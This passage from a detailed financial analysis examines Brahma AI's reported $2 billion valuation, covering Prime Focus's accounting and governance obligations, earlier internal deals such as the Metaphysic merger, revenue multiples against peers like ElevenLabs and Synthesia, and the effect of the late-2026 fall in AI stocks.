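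At the headline $2 billion valuation, 65.67% of Brahma is worth $1.31 billion, or about Rs 12,600 crore. The gain would be smaller after subtracting book value and allowing for DNEG's weaker shares, but it could still be much larger than Prime Focus's ordinary profits. Excluding it from Prime Focus's results for the year to March 2027 would show more clearly how the business did.

No such gain had appeared by the end of September. Mint's *Ramayana effect?* reports quarterly revenue of Rs 1,410.17 crore and total income of Rs 1,446.59 crore for Prime Focus, so other income was only about Rs 36 crore. Exceptional items were a loss of Rs 2.11 crore. Prime Focus therefore almost certainly still treated Brahma as a subsidiary on 30 September. Brahma's cash would still have been included in the group's figures, which also strengthens the case that Multiples' money had not arrived.

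### A holding company with 76% of net worth and no turnover

According to the filing, as reported by NDTV Profit, Brahma AI Holdings accounts for 76.37% of Prime Focus's consolidated net worth and had no turnover in the year to March 2026. At first sight, the company seems to hold most of the group's value but have no business.

The turnover is nil apparently because it covers only the holding company. In a December 2024 filing, Prime Focus said it planned for the Jersey company to raise money from investors and set up subsidiaries to run the software business. Customers pay those subsidiaries.

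Net worth is what a company owns minus what it owes. In March 2025 the Jersey company's net worth was $108.1 million, or about Rs 924 crore at the exchange rate in the April filing. Nearly all of it was Metaphysic shares, which came from a single acquisition and were recorded at cost. The April filing's percentages imply a net worth of about Rs 1,003 crore for the whole Prime Focus group, so the Jersey company's was about 92% of the group's.

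These percentages do not show how the group's value is divided among its companies. A holding company counts its shares in a subsidiary as an asset, the subsidiary counts its own assets, and the group accounts remove the overlap. Other companies in the group may also owe more than they own. If so, the percentages can add up to well over 100%.

The balance sheet in the March 2025 accounts shows $108.2 million from issuing shares, but the cash flow statement shows $138.0 million, and a buyer should ask why. The company prepared these accounts only for consolidation, so full audited accounts for March 2026 would be a better basis for any calculation.

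### Whether shareholders had to vote

Under Regulation 24 of the Securities and Exchange Board of India's (SEBI) listing rules, a listed company needs a special resolution to reduce its holding in a material subsidiary to 50% or less by disposing of shares, or to cease to exercise control over it. A special resolution requires at least three votes in favour for every vote against. A subsidiary is material if it has more than 10% of the group's turnover or net worth, and Brahma AI Holdings is well above that threshold.

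Prime Focus would keep more than 50% of the shares but give up control, so the rule seems to require a vote. The company could argue that the restriction covers only disposals of shares, whereas Brahma is issuing new ones. This argument is weaker if DNEG gave some of its own shares to the founders or exchanged voting shares for low-vote ones. A lawyer would need to know how Prime Focus would give up control to give a firm answer.

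SEBI also requires a shareholder vote on large related party transactions, generally those above 10% of yearly turnover for a group of this size. On 2024-25 figures, the threshold would be about Rs 360 crore, or $38 million. Related parties may not vote in favour, so A2R could not use its votes to pass the resolution. HDFC Securities' summary of the filing classes the Multiples investment as a related party transaction, though Multiples has no known earlier tie to the group. The label may reflect the group companies' part in the deal, or the summary may be wrong.

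Other parts of the deal have clearer links to insiders. Prime Focus's *Intimation under Regulation 30* (2026) records that Björgólfsson, one of the backers Malhotra named, joined the company's board in January 2026. Narasimhan runs Brahma, and a grant to him of 2% of the company would be worth more than the limit at the headline price. Prime Focus described DNEG's $90.09 million sale of the Indian company as a related party transaction. It came to about 21% of the group's 2024-25 turnover. Prime Focus reported that its audit committee had approved the restructuring and that the price was at arm's length, meaning what unrelated parties would have agreed. Shareholders may also have given a general approval at an earlier meeting.

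Press reports of the September deal mention board approval but not a shareholder vote. The January 2026 ballot concerned only the appointment of three directors. Prime Focus called its annual meeting for 30 September, according to Live Terminal, a website that reproduces exchange notices. Indian companies must normally give 21 days' notice, so the agenda would have gone out about two weeks before the board approved the deal, though it could still have included a resolution in general terms. The voting results from that meeting and any later postal ballot would show whether shareholders approved the loss of control.

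Prime Focus has held such votes before. Its *Notice* (2025) called a meeting for July 2025 to approve issuing shares for cash and in exchange for other securities. If the company puts the Brahma deal to a special resolution, A2R's 53% would not guarantee approval, since holders of about 18% of all shares could defeat the resolution if they all voted against it. But SEBI has observed that small shareholders barely take part in electronic votes, a remark Prime Focus repeated in its January ballot notice.

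### Independence, and what small shareholders give up

Brahma wants to sell software to film studios and broadcasters, and some of its potential customers compete with DNEG. A rival effects company might refuse to put unreleased footage on a system that DNEG controls. Raj reported that Brahma has its own board and governance, and taking most of the votes away from Prime Focus makes that separation more believable.

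It also makes raising money easier, because new investors have less reason to fear that the parent will run Brahma for its own benefit. Dealings between the two can be large, as with the $90 million sale of the Indian company. According to Business Today, the deal also separates Brahma's funding from the visual effects business and could prepare Brahma for a listing. Staff may also value shares in an independent software company more than shares in an Indian film-services group.

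Prime Focus's small shareholders would benefit from all this if it made Brahma grow faster. But they are giving up control of a company they largely paid for. Buyers usually pay extra for control, and there is no sign that Prime Focus received anything for its votes. Prime Focus also can't make Brahma pay dividends, so its shareholders may wait years for any cash from a stake that looks very valuable on paper. Stock markets often discount such stakes for that reason.

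Their money may also be at risk through a loan. Under an agreement dated 1 April 2026, Prime Focus lent Brahma's Indian company part of the money it had raised in its own share issue. The agency monitoring that issue could not verify how the money was finally used. This isn't evidence of misuse, but Prime Focus would have less power over the borrower once it lost control of Brahma.

Disclosure about Brahma will also shrink. Accounting rules require summary figures for an important associate, including revenue and profit, but SEBI's rules on subsidiaries would no longer cover Brahma's dealings with its own executives. The people most affected are increasingly individuals. According to Mint's *₹4K cr Ramayana movie VFX maker parent Prime Focus shares in focus*, retail investors more than doubled their holding in Prime Focus over the past year, while foreign investors cut theirs from 11% to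 less than 3%.

Insiders' interests differ from those of Prime Focus's other shareholders. Narasimhan appears to own about 1.5% of Prime Focus, so he would bear very little of the cost of any Brahma shares he received directly. Independence is a good reason to reduce Prime Focus's votes, but it doesn't justify giving founders a large stake or keeping the terms secret. Prime Focus could answer much of the objection by publishing the share classes, the names of the main voting shareholders and the price the founders paid.

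## Comparing the price with earlier transactions

Brahma is private and has no daily share price, so one of the best checks on its new valuation is what people paid for the company, or for parts of it, in earlier deals. The most important of these is the Metaphysic merger of February 2025, and many reports got its price wrong.

Storyboard18's *Prime Focus expands AI leadership with Brahma’s $1.43 billion acquisition of Metaphysic* wrongly gives $1.43 billion as Metaphysic's price in its headline, although the article correctly gives that figure as Brahma's value after the deal. Rediff's *Prime Focus Acquires Metaphysic for AI Content Creation* has the same error in a summary above an accurate news agency story. *Metaphysic Acquired by DNEG’s Brahma AI* (2025), from Metaphysic's lawyers, Simpson Thacher, confirms that $1.43 billion was the value of the combined business.

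A reader who believed the headlines would think the merged company was worth far more than $1.43 billion, and might consider the 2026 price a bargain.

### What Brahma paid for Metaphysic

The actual price was $130 million (Rs 1,111 crore), according to Prime Focus' *Outcome of the meeting of the Board of Directors* (2026). The group paid in shares of a subsidiary.

The buyer recorded most of the price as goodwill, which is the amount paid above the value of identifiable assets (such as software and customer contracts) minus debts. Goodwill covers things like the staff's skills and the hope of growth.

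| | First estimate | Final figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price | Rs 1,111.0 crore | Rs 1,111.0 crore |
| Identifiable assets less debts | Rs 141.6 crore | Rs 77.6 crore |
| Goodwill | Rs 969.4 crore | Rs 1,033.4 crore |
| Goodwill as a share of the price | 87% | 93% |

The group added the last Rs 64 crore of goodwill in the quarter to December 2025, after cutting its valuation of Metaphysic's identifiable assets to about $9 million, little more than half the first estimate. Metaphysic reported equity of $30.3 million in its own accounts, but nearly all of that consisted of loans it had made to related parties. If the borrowers were its own subsidiaries, the loans would cancel out in the group accounts.

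High goodwill is normal for a young software company, but it means the purchase was mostly a bet on people and future sales. The group must write goodwill down if the business performs worse than expected. Prime Focus (2026) reported no such write-down among its exceptional items for the year to March 2026.

Brahma AI Holdings valued its Metaphysic shares at $100.8 million in March 2025, about $29 million less than the purchase price in the group accounts. The difference is close to Metaphysic's share capital of $29.8 million, so another group company may have recorded that part of the purchase. A buyer should ask the company to reconcile the two figures.

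### Checking the price against the shares

If Metaphysic's owners received shares worth $130 million in a company worth $1.43 billion, they got 9.1% of it. The remaining 90.9% roughly fits the 89.27% of votes that Prime Focus held before the 2026 round.

The figures fit better with the $25 million that outsiders invested at the same time included. The Week's *Prime Focus's Brahma acquires Metaphysic* attributes all of it to United Al Saqer, while TelecomTalk's *Brahma Acquires Metaphysic to Expand AI-Powered Content Creation Capabilities* attributes it to United Al Saqer and DNEG together. If it all came from United Al Saqer, outsiders would own $155 million of the $1.43 billion, or 10.8%, and DNEG the other 89.2%.

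The money probably arrived in stages. Brahma AI Holdings' accounts show that by March 2025 it had issued less than $10 million of new shares, if any, beyond those for Metaphysic. DNEG's stake of 90.20% a year later implies that outsiders had invested about $10 million by then. For the stake to fall to 89.27% by September 2026, they would have had to invest about $15 million more at the 2025 price. Other small share issues could have produced the same percentages, but the total of $25 million suggests that United Al Saqer paid nearly all of it.

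The parties seem to have used the $1.43 billion figure to divide up the shares. That makes it better evidence of Brahma's value than a number invented for a press release, but it doesn't show that Brahma was worth that much.

A price paid in shares depends on the value the parties give those shares. If they had halved every figure, putting Metaphysic at $65 million and the merged company at $715 million, Metaphysic's owners would still have received 9.1% of the same business. In effect, the two sides negotiated a ratio of about one to ten between the value of Metaphysic and the value of the rest of Brahma.

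Both sides also had reasons to prefer the larger numbers. DNEG could say it owned a subsidiary worth more than a billion dollars, and Metaphysic's investors could report a higher price for their holdings. Accounting rules require the buyer to record the shares it issues at fair value. Auditors review the estimate of that value, but for an unlisted company the estimate is often based on the deal itself.

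Cash is a better test of the price, because an investor who overpays in cash loses money. But the cash came to only $25 million, less than 2% of the valuation. United Al Saqer had also agreed to invest $200 million in DNEG the year before, so a high price for Brahma helped support its earlier investment.

### The internal sale of the CLEAR business

Prime Focus sold its holding in Prime Focus Technologies, the company behind CLEAR, to DNEG S.à r.l. in the quarter to June 2024. The price was Rs 693 crore, a fair value determined by an independent valuer. That was $83 million at the exchange rate of the time, roughly 83.5 rupees to the dollar, and would be about $72 million at the September 2026 rate.

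The price had two parts. Prime Focus asked shareholders in its *Postal Ballot Notice* (2024) to approve Rs 303.77 crore for the shares it already held. The remaining Rs 389 crore, more than half the price, was for new shares that Prime Focus received by converting a loan to the business, which a later addendum added to the sale (Prime Focus, *Update on divestment of equity shareholding of the Company*).

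Shareholders approved this sale, and related parties could not vote in favour. But Malhotra was a director of both the seller and the buyer, and shareholders could inspect the valuer's report only on request and only until voting ended. India's market regulator has also pursued a case over older transfers within the group.

Far And Wide Production And Distribution, an outside investor, objected to the price. It held shares in Prime Focus Technologies and debentures, a form of debt, that were due to convert into more shares. In a May 2024 notice, Prime Focus Technologies told its shareholders that Far And Wide believed the sale price of Rs 1,896.8 a share valued the company substantially below the Rs 700 crore minimum in its agreement. Far And Wide wanted its money back instead of shares.

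That doesn't prove the price was too low. Far And Wide had reason to refuse conversion because it would have received 75,245 shares, worth about Rs 14 crore at the sale price, instead of a Rs 30 crore repayment. If it had thought the shares were worth more than twice the sale price, it would have done better to take them. Its refusal suggests that the internal price was not absurdly low.

The planned transfer of the same company to Brahma AI Holdings in April 2026 was priced at $90.09 million, not much more than in 2024. By then some of the company's business was going to DNEG, so the two prices don't cover quite the same business. Still, less than six months before the $2 billion round, the group valued the company behind CLEAR at about 5% of Brahma's $1.85 billion pre-money valuation.

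### What could explain the rest of the $1.43 billion

The recorded prices cover only a small part of the 2025 valuation:

| | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Metaphysic, February 2025 | $130 million |
| Prime Focus Technologies, June 2024 | $83 million |
| New cash announced with the merger | $25 million |
| Total | $238 million |
| Valuation of the merged company | $1,430 million |
| Difference | $1,192 million |

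Several things could account for the difference of almost $1.2 billion:

- DNEG contributed visual effects and animation technology that it had developed itself. Companies often spend years building such software without ever putting a market price on it.
- Ziva was part of the plan. Malhotra said the group had acquired it in 2024, but its value belongs in this calculation only if Brahma received it.
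- The parties expected gains from combining the businesses, for example by selling Metaphysic's digital faces to CLEAR's existing customers.
- The internal price for CLEAR may have been too low, or its value may have risen by February 2025.

Even if CLEAR was worth five times its internal price, about $860 million of the gap would remain unexplained. Most of the valuation must therefore have come from DNEG's technology and from expectations about the future. An investor would want to know how much value the parties assigned to each, and which contracts transferred the technology. It would also help to know which intangible assets (such as software and rights) made up the Rs 176 crore that the group wrote off in the quarter of the merger, after taking them out of use.

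DNEG included CLEAR in its description of the merged company in February 2025, so the $1.43 billion valuation probably counted it. Yet Brahma AI Holdings did not own CLEAR, and the group agreed to the $90.09 million transfer more than a year later. If DNEG's 89% stake already included credit for CLEAR, Brahma would be paying for it twice. If the 2025 valuation left CLEAR out, some of the increase since then comes from adding another business. The merger agreement should show whether the valuation included CLEAR.

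### The valuation reports on Brahma's parent

No valuation report on Brahma itself appears to be public. Two reports from July 2025 value all of DNEG S.à r.l., which owned the visual effects business and about 90% of Brahma, but neither values Brahma separately.

Both valuers used a discounted cash flow calculation. They took management's forecasts of DNEG's cash flow up to March 2030, reduced later amounts to reflect the wait and the risk, and added a value for all the years after that. SSPA & Co.'s *Report on Valuation of Equity Shares of DNEG S.A.R.L* (2025) and Maitri Valuation's *Valuation Report of Prime Focus Limited and DNEG S.A.R.L* (2025) arrived at exactly the same price per share. The assumptions behind that price, which Maitri Valuation (2025) set out two weeks later in a letter, were quite different:

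| | SSPA & Co. | Maitri Valuation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly discount rate | 12.33% | 12.10% |
| Yearly growth after March 2030 | 3% | 6% |
| DNEG shares counted | 53.8 million | 51.8 million |
| Value per share | Rs 3,072.99 | Rs 3,072.99 |

The valuers also defined cash flow differently, which could offset some of the difference in growth rates. But two separate calculations with these inputs are very unlikely to agree to the hundredth of a rupee by chance. One valuer may have worked towards the other's answer, so the second report adds little independent evidence.

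Maitri Valuation put DNEG's equity at $1.85 billion, about four-fifths of which came from the years after March 2030. It assumed growth of 6% a year forever, which is generous. Using SSPA & Co.'s 3% instead, and changing nothing else, cuts the result to about $1.33 billion.

Results also fell short of the forecasts in the first year. The forecasts put DNEG's pre-tax profit at $103.8 million for the year to March 2026. The whole Prime Focus group, of which DNEG is by far the largest part, reported a pre-tax profit of Rs 334 crore, or about $39 million at the exchange rate used in the valuation.

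The figures in these reports can still be used to check whether $1.43 billion was plausible. At that price, DNEG's 90% of Brahma was worth about $1.29 billion. Subtracting this from $1.85 billion leaves $560 million for the visual effects business after its debts, which is possible for a company with large debts. With 3% growth, only about $40 million would be left. In that case, either the market valued one of the world's best-known effects studios at almost nothing, or $1.43 billion was too high for Brahma.

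An earlier deal raises a similar doubt. In July 2024, DNEG announced United Al Saqer's $200 million investment at an enterprise value of more than $2 billion for the whole group, including Brahma. Enterprise value includes a company's debt as well as its shares. If the group's net debt was around $500 million, close to the amount it refinanced in 2026, all its shares were worth about $1.5 billion. Seven months later, Brahma alone was valued at almost as much, and Metaphysic accounted for only $130 million of that.

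### How much the price has risen since 2025

The right comparison for the $1.43 billion is the 2026 pre-money valuation of $1.85 billion, an increase of 29% in 19 months, or about 18% a year. Using the $2 billion post-money valuation would give 40%, but would count the investors' new cash as growth.

The price of each share may have risen much less than Brahma's valuation. At the 2025 valuation, DNEG's 89.27% of Brahma was worth $1.28 billion. If the reported 65.67% is DNEG's stake after the 2026 deal, that stake is worth $1.31 billion at the new valuation, 3% more. If 65.67% is Prime Focus's share, DNEG owns about 74.4%, worth $1.49 billion, or 17% more than in 2025.

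Shares for founders and staff probably explain the difference. If Brahma issued them as new shares and the $2 billion includes them, the price per share rose by only 3% or 17%, and much of the higher valuation reflects a larger number of shares. If DNEG instead handed over some of its own shares, the price per share could have risen by the full 29%, but DNEG gave away part of that gain. The issue prices in Brahma's share records for 2025 and 2026 would show which happened.

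The 2026 price is better supported. Multiples, a new outside investor, committed $100 million in cash, four times the amount announced with the merger. Unlike Metaphysic's owners, who were paid in Brahma shares, Multiples gets a smaller stake for its money if the valuation is higher, so it had a strong reason to negotiate the price down.

The $1.43 billion figure may well have served as a floor in the negotiations with Multiples, because companies and their existing investors dislike selling shares below the last announced price. Multiples could also accept a higher valuation in return for the protections that come with preferred shares. Its investment is good evidence that Brahma is worth far more than the $238 million of recorded prices and cash, but it can't show that the 2025 valuation was right.

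## Comparing the price with revenue and with competitors

Revenue offers a way to check the $2 billion valuation separately from what others agreed to pay for Brahma, or parts of it, in earlier deals. Investors often price young software companies by their revenue multiple, the valuation divided by yearly revenue, because such companies rarely have much profit.

When Brahma AI announced the round, it told Mint that its revenue was about $45 million in 2024 and $74 million in 2025, and was on track to exceed $130 million in 2026.

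| Year | Revenue | Growth | $2 billion as a multiple of revenue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $45 million | | 44 |
| 2025 | $74 million | 64% | 27 |
| 2026, expected | $130 million | 76% | 15 |

The $2 billion valuation is 27 or 15 times Brahma's revenue, depending on the year used. The lower multiple is based on expected 2026 revenue, so it is fair only if Brahma reaches $130 million, and it should be compared only with other companies' 2026 multiples. Comparing it with a competitor's multiple of 2025 revenue makes Brahma look much cheaper than it is.

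The multiple also depends on what "tracking" means. Brahma gave the figure in September, with a quarter of the year to go, and may have either added signed contracts to revenue already earned or multiplied a recent month's revenue by twelve. If monthly revenue rose steadily from $7 million in January to $10.8 million in September and kept rising at that pace, multiplying September's revenue by twelve would give $130 million, but actual 2026 revenue would be about $115 million. The multiple would then be about 17.

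### What the pro forma figures include

All three figures are pro forma, meaning they combine the businesses now in Brahma as if they had always been one company. This is a sensible way to measure growth, since otherwise the purchase of Metaphysic would look like a sudden rise in sales. But Brahma chooses which businesses to count and has not published the list.

The choice isn't obvious, because the group kept moving companies around. Prime Focus's directors' report for 2025-26 records new Brahma subsidiaries in California in June 2025 and in Abu Dhabi that December. The Canadian company moved from the old US arm to the Californian subsidiary on 31 March 2026, a day before the group agreed to sell the old US arm to DNEG.

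Audited accounts are only partly useful for comparing the price with revenue. Brahma AI Holdings, which has no sales of its own, lost $116,345 after tax in the year to March 2025, all of it from finance costs. Brahma AI India Technologies had no revenue either. Its only asset was Rs 100,000 (about $1,200) in cash, according to Shivkumar & Associates' *Independent Auditors' Report*.

Brahma AI Services India, the company behind CLEAR, had audited turnover of Rs 380.23 crore in 2024-25. That is $44.5 million at the exchange rate in Prime Focus's April filing, almost exactly the pro forma revenue Brahma gives for 2024.

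The match may mean that the $45 million came only from the old CLEAR business. In that case, the 2024 figure leaves out Metaphysic, and some of the 64% growth in 2025 came from buying it.

It may also be a coincidence, because about half of that turnover has since gone to DNEG. On 30 March 2026, the Indian company agreed to sell two businesses, "TCS" and restoration, as well as the US arm. Whalesbook's *Prime Focus Restructures* puts the turnover of those two businesses at Rs 102.62 crore.

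| Brahma AI Services India | Turnover |
| --- | --- |
| 2024-25, with subsidiaries | Rs 380.23 crore |
| Less the US arm | Rs 90.49 crore |
| Less "TCS" and restoration | Rs 102.62 crore |
| What remains | Rs 187.12 crore |
| 2025-26, as reported in September 2026 | Rs 202.84 crore |

The last figure comes from HDFC Securities' summary of the September filing. It is 47% lower than the previous year's full turnover, but about 8% higher than what remains of that turnover after the sales. The second comparison is probably closer to the truth, but it is rough because the 2025-26 figure may leave out subsidiaries and the businesses may have sold to one another.

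Rs 202.84 crore is $21 million to $24 million, depending on the exchange rate, which is less than a third of the $74 million Brahma gives for 2025. The rest must come from Metaphysic, from technology and contracts that DNEG contributed, or from businesses that have since left.

If the pro forma figures cover only what Brahma has kept, and CLEAR goes on growing by 8% a year, revenue divides roughly like this:

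| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLEAR business that stayed | $22 million | $23 million | $25 million |
| Everything else | $23 million | $51 million | $105 million |
| Total | $45 million | $74 million | $130 million |

On these assumptions, "everything else" more than doubled in 2025 and is doubling again in 2026. It would account for nearly all the growth, but no public accounts appear to show it separately. An investor should ask for the 2025-26 accounts of the former Metaphysic companies and a table that reconciles every Brahma company's audited revenue with the $74 million.

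That table should exclude one-off payments. Whalesbook reports that the March agreement also assigned software rights for Rs 75.20 crore, about $8 million. If a Brahma company received that money and booked it as revenue, the payment would raise one year's sales without adding a customer.

### Software subscriptions and service work

Brahma describes itself as an operating system for audiovisual content, which suggests that customers pay a regular fee for software, but some of the businesses behind it worked project by project. Restoring an old film, preparing versions for a broadcaster or altering an actor's mouth movements to match a new language can take a lot of skilled labour, even with good AI tools.

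Investors pay more for subscription revenue than for project revenue because subscriptions tend to renew and serving another customer costs little, while a company has to win each new project. If half of Brahma's $130 million in revenue came from service work valued at twice its revenue, that half would be worth $130 million. The other $65 million of revenue would then have to support the remaining $1.87 billion of the valuation, or about 29 times that revenue.

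The companies have not published the split, and headcount gives only a weak clue. If Brahma has the 800 people DNEG expected after the Metaphysic merger, its revenue per person would be about $93,000 in 2025 and $163,000 in 2026. Established software companies often earn $200,000 or more per person, so the 2025 figure looks closer to that of a services business. But many of Brahma's staff work in India, where salaries are lower, and some have presumably moved to DNEG with the businesses DNEG bought.

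Those sales to DNEG probably made Brahma more of a software company, since restoration, at least, sounds like service work. The best evidence would be a list of contracts showing how much of each customer's payment recurs without a new order.

### Sales to DNEG and to the group's own film

DNEG is Brahma's largest shareholder, and Brahma also lists it as a distribution partner. DNEG may buy Brahma's tools for its own effects work, resell them to film studios, or both. Neither company has said how much money passes between them.

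*Ramayana* is the clearest case. Brahma's voice and lip-sync tools are central to a plan to release the film in nearly 50 languages, according to Business Today. Business Today's *Prime Focus shares climb; Ramayana's Rs 4,000 cr plus budget* (2026) describes Prime Focus, Brahma's parent, as the film's main co-producer and technical partner through its production arm and DNEG. Brahma is doing real work on the film, and a second part is due, but a sale to its parent is weak evidence that unrelated customers will buy.

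Sales to related parties could also inflate Brahma's growth rate. In a hypothetical case where related parties paid Brahma $10 million in 2025 and $30 million in 2026, revenue from everyone else would have risen from $64 million to $100 million, an increase of 56%, compared with 76% for total revenue. Brahma could settle the matter by publishing the actual amounts.

The multiple gives the group a reason to have DNEG pay Brahma generously. At 15 times revenue, an extra $1 million a year from DNEG would support another $15 million of Brahma's valuation, about two-thirds of which belongs to DNEG. Nothing suggests that the group has set prices with this in mind, but an investor would want to compare DNEG's terms with those of an unrelated studio.

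Shared customers raise a similar problem. Zerodha's *Prime Focus* carries a Reuters summary of a note by the broker ICICI Securities, which lists Warner Bros among the group's recurring customers. Warner Bros is also one of Brahma's main customers. If a studio buys visual effects and dubbing together, someone has to decide how much of the bill counts as each company's revenue.

### What losing three customers would do

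Mint reports that about 80% of Brahma's revenue comes from 24 large customers. On revenue of $130 million, that is about $104 million, or an average of $4.3 million per customer.

Losing three average customers would cost Brahma $13 million a year, a tenth of its revenue. Growth in 2026 would have been 58% without them instead of 76%. At 15 times revenue, the loss would reduce the valuation by about $200 million, twice what Multiples is investing.

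Individual customers probably pay very different amounts from the average. If the three largest each pay twice the average, losing them would cost $26 million, a fifth of revenue. An investor should therefore see a list of the 24 customers and what each pays, and should count companies under common ownership as one customer.

Mint adds that relationships typically run three to five years. If customers sign contracts of that length, next year's revenue would be fairly safe. But the figure could also be how long existing customers have stayed. Since Brahma is only about two years old, those customers would have started with CLEAR or Metaphysic, and they may be free to leave at short notice.

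Even with firm contracts averaging four years, about six of the 24 would come up for renewal each year, representing about $26 million of revenue.

### High margins and "close to break-even"

Brahma told Mint that it has high gross margins and is close to break-even despite heavy spending on research and growth. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, such as computing and support. The company gave no percentage, so the claim is hard to judge. Generating video takes far more computing than storing it, so the newer products may earn less on each dollar of sales than CLEAR does.

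High margins also mean that a company loses more profit when sales fall. If Brahma's gross margin is 75%, losing $13 million of revenue would remove nearly $10 million of gross profit. A company that had been breaking even would then lose that amount each year until it cut costs or replaced the lost customers.

"Break-even" can refer to several measures. Many companies use earnings before interest, tax and the gradual write-down of assets, which can leave out much of the cost of developing software if the company records that spending as an asset. Companies have less room to improve their cash flow through their choice of accounting method.

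Prime Focus's 2026 loan to Brahma's Indian company at least needs an explanation. A company near break-even may borrow to grow faster, to repay an older loan, or because customers pay late. Monthly cash balances would show which reason applies.

### How competitors are priced

Mint names Synthesia, HeyGen, ElevenLabs and Runway as Brahma's peers. The figures for the first three come from their own announcements, and Runway's valuation comes from press reports of its funding round. Most of these sources give annual recurring revenue, which is current subscription revenue scaled to a full year.

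| Company | Valuation and date | Yearly revenue and date | Multiple | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ElevenLabs | $11 billion, February 2026 | Over $330 million, end of 2025 | About 33 | Company |
| Runway | $5.3 billion, February 2026 | No official figure | | Press |
| Synthesia | $4 billion, January 2026 | Over $100 million, April 2025 | Below 40 | Company |
| HeyGen | $500 million, June 2024 | Over $35 million, June 2024 | About 14 | Company |
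| Brahma AI | $2 billion, September 2026 | $130 million, expected for 2026 | About 15 | Mint |

Companies in this field raise money often, so some of these valuations may be out of date. HeyGen's is particularly old, and the company said in October 2025 that its recurring revenue had passed $100 million. Synthesia's revenue figure is nine months older than its valuation, so its multiple in January 2026 was below 40.

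On these numbers Brahma costs less than half as much per dollar of revenue as ElevenLabs. That could make it a bargain, but the businesses differ in ways that would justify a discount:

- ElevenLabs generates speech and sells it to anyone, from single creators to large companies, including developers who build it into their own products. It doesn't depend on a couple of dozen accounts.
- Synthesia makes presenter videos for company training and communication. Customers type a script and a digital presenter reads it, so each video needs little help from Synthesia's staff.
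- HeyGen sells similar presenters and video translation, with more of a following among marketers and small businesses.
- Runway develops models that generate video from text or images. It has to pay for training them, but it owns the result.

Brahma overlaps with all four and also manages customers' archives, which none of them has as its main business. A broadcaster that keeps its whole library in CLEAR would have trouble leaving, which makes Brahma somewhat more valuable. Brahma plans to run on other suppliers' AI models. This saves it the cost of keeping up with those suppliers, but competitors can pay to use many of the same models.

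The comparison with Prime Focus is less flattering. Its shares closed at about Rs 270 in mid-November, according to HDFC Securities. With about 776 million shares, the group was worth around Rs 21,000 crore ($2.2 billion), or about 4.5 times its 2025-26 revenue. If Brahma is worth $2 billion, Prime Focus's stake in it accounts for $1.16 billion to $1.31 billion of the group's value. The rest of the group would then be worth about twice its revenue, before counting its debts.

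So stock market investors either accept a value of about $2 billion for Brahma and put a low price on the effects business, or they value Brahma at less than Multiples did. The share price can't show which, but it does show that a contract's value depends heavily on which company holds it, since a dollar of revenue is worth several times more in Brahma than in the effects business.

### How large the market might be

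In Prime Focus's announcement of the Google Cloud partnership, Narasimhan predicted that Brahma's total addressable market would exceed $130 billion by 2030. A total addressable market is the total customers might spend each year on the kinds of product a company sells, from any supplier.

The market research firm Grand View Research, as quoted by Mint, estimated the market for AI-generated content at $12.9 billion to $14.8 billion in 2024 and expected it to reach $53.8 billion to $80.1 billion by the early 2030s. Brahma's figure is 1.6 to 2.4 times that forecast, for the same date or an earlier one.

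The two figures may cover different things. Brahma's customers also pay for archive management, translation and dubbing, which could reasonably add tens of billions. But the company does not appear to have published a breakdown, so outsiders cannot check which industries it counted or whether it counted any spending twice.

The difference matters less for pricing the deal than it seems, because Brahma's expected 2026 revenue is a thousandth of $130 billion and even the lowest forecast leaves it plenty of room to grow. The market's growth rate is more useful. The fastest growth within Grand View's range, from $12.9 billion in 2024 to $80.1 billion by 2030, is about 36% a year. If Brahma needs to grow faster than that for several years, it has to win business from competitors as well as grow with the market.

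### What Multiples needs to triple its money

Private equity firms often aim for a return of two or three times their investment. For Multiples to triple its $100 million in five years, a return of about 25% a year, its 5% stake would have to be worth $300 million and Brahma $6 billion.

Brahma will probably sell for less than 15 times revenue in 2031, because buyers pay lower multiples as growth slows. At eight times revenue, it would need $750 million in revenue to be worth $6 billion. Its revenue would have to grow about 42% a year for five years to reach that from $130 million.

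| Multiple in 2031 | Revenue needed | Growth needed each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | $1.2 billion | 56% |
| 8 | $750 million | 42% |
| 10 | $600 million | 36% |
| 15 | $400 million | 25% |

Brahma could average 42% growth even if its growth slowed each year. Growing by 65% in 2027, then 50%, 40%, 32% and 25%, would bring it close to $750 million. Those rates are all lower than the 76% it expects for 2026, but few companies grow that fast for five years.

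This calculation assumes that Brahma issues no more shares. If later investors and staff grants reduced Multiples' stake from 5% to 4%, Brahma would have to be worth $7.5 billion. At eight times revenue, it would need about $940 million of revenue, which means growing 48% a year. A company close to break-even has less need to sell shares, so whether the claim about profits is true affects the return as well as the risk.

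Multiples would need much less growth to get its $100 million back. At eight times revenue, Brahma would be worth $2 billion once its revenue reached $250 million, which would take growth of 14% a year. Multiples may also have a liquidation preference that would protect it if Brahma fell short.

### The fall in AI shares after September

The parties agreed the price on 23 September, near the top of the market. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% and closed about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Chip stocks fell further, and the PHLX chip index lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

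A private company's valuation doesn't move with the market, so Brahma's stayed at $2 billion while public share prices fell. If its business had lost 12% of its value, as the Nasdaq did, its pre-money valuation would be $1.63 billion, or $1.78 billion with the $150 million of new cash. If the fall had been 25%, the total including the cash would be $1.54 billion, and Multiples' 5% would be worth $77 million, ignoring any preference.

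The chip index is probably too harsh a comparison for Brahma. Reuters reported that investors were worried partly about the cost of data centres and whether they would pay off. Brahma rents computing power instead of building data centres, and might even gain if rental prices fell. But a lower market makes it harder for Multiples to eventually get its money out by listing Brahma's shares or selling the company at a good price.

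HDFC Securities reports that Prime Focus's shares had fallen about 5% in the month to mid-November but were still up 61% over the year. The release of *Ramayana* was also affecting the shares, so their price is weak evidence of how investors saw Brahma.

The fall matters more because it was unclear whether the deal had closed. HDFC Securities' summary of the filing lists approval by Prime Focus's shareholders among the conditions. Contracts like this often let an investor withdraw if the company itself suffers serious harm, but usually not because of a general market fall. Multiples therefore probably has to pay the September price if the conditions are met.

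Raj reported a further $100 million of interest from investors who are under no such obligation. If they buy at the September share price, that will be better evidence for the valuation than the original announcement. If Brahma has to offer them a lower price or stronger protections, the September valuation was out of date within weeks.

### The case for paying $2 billion

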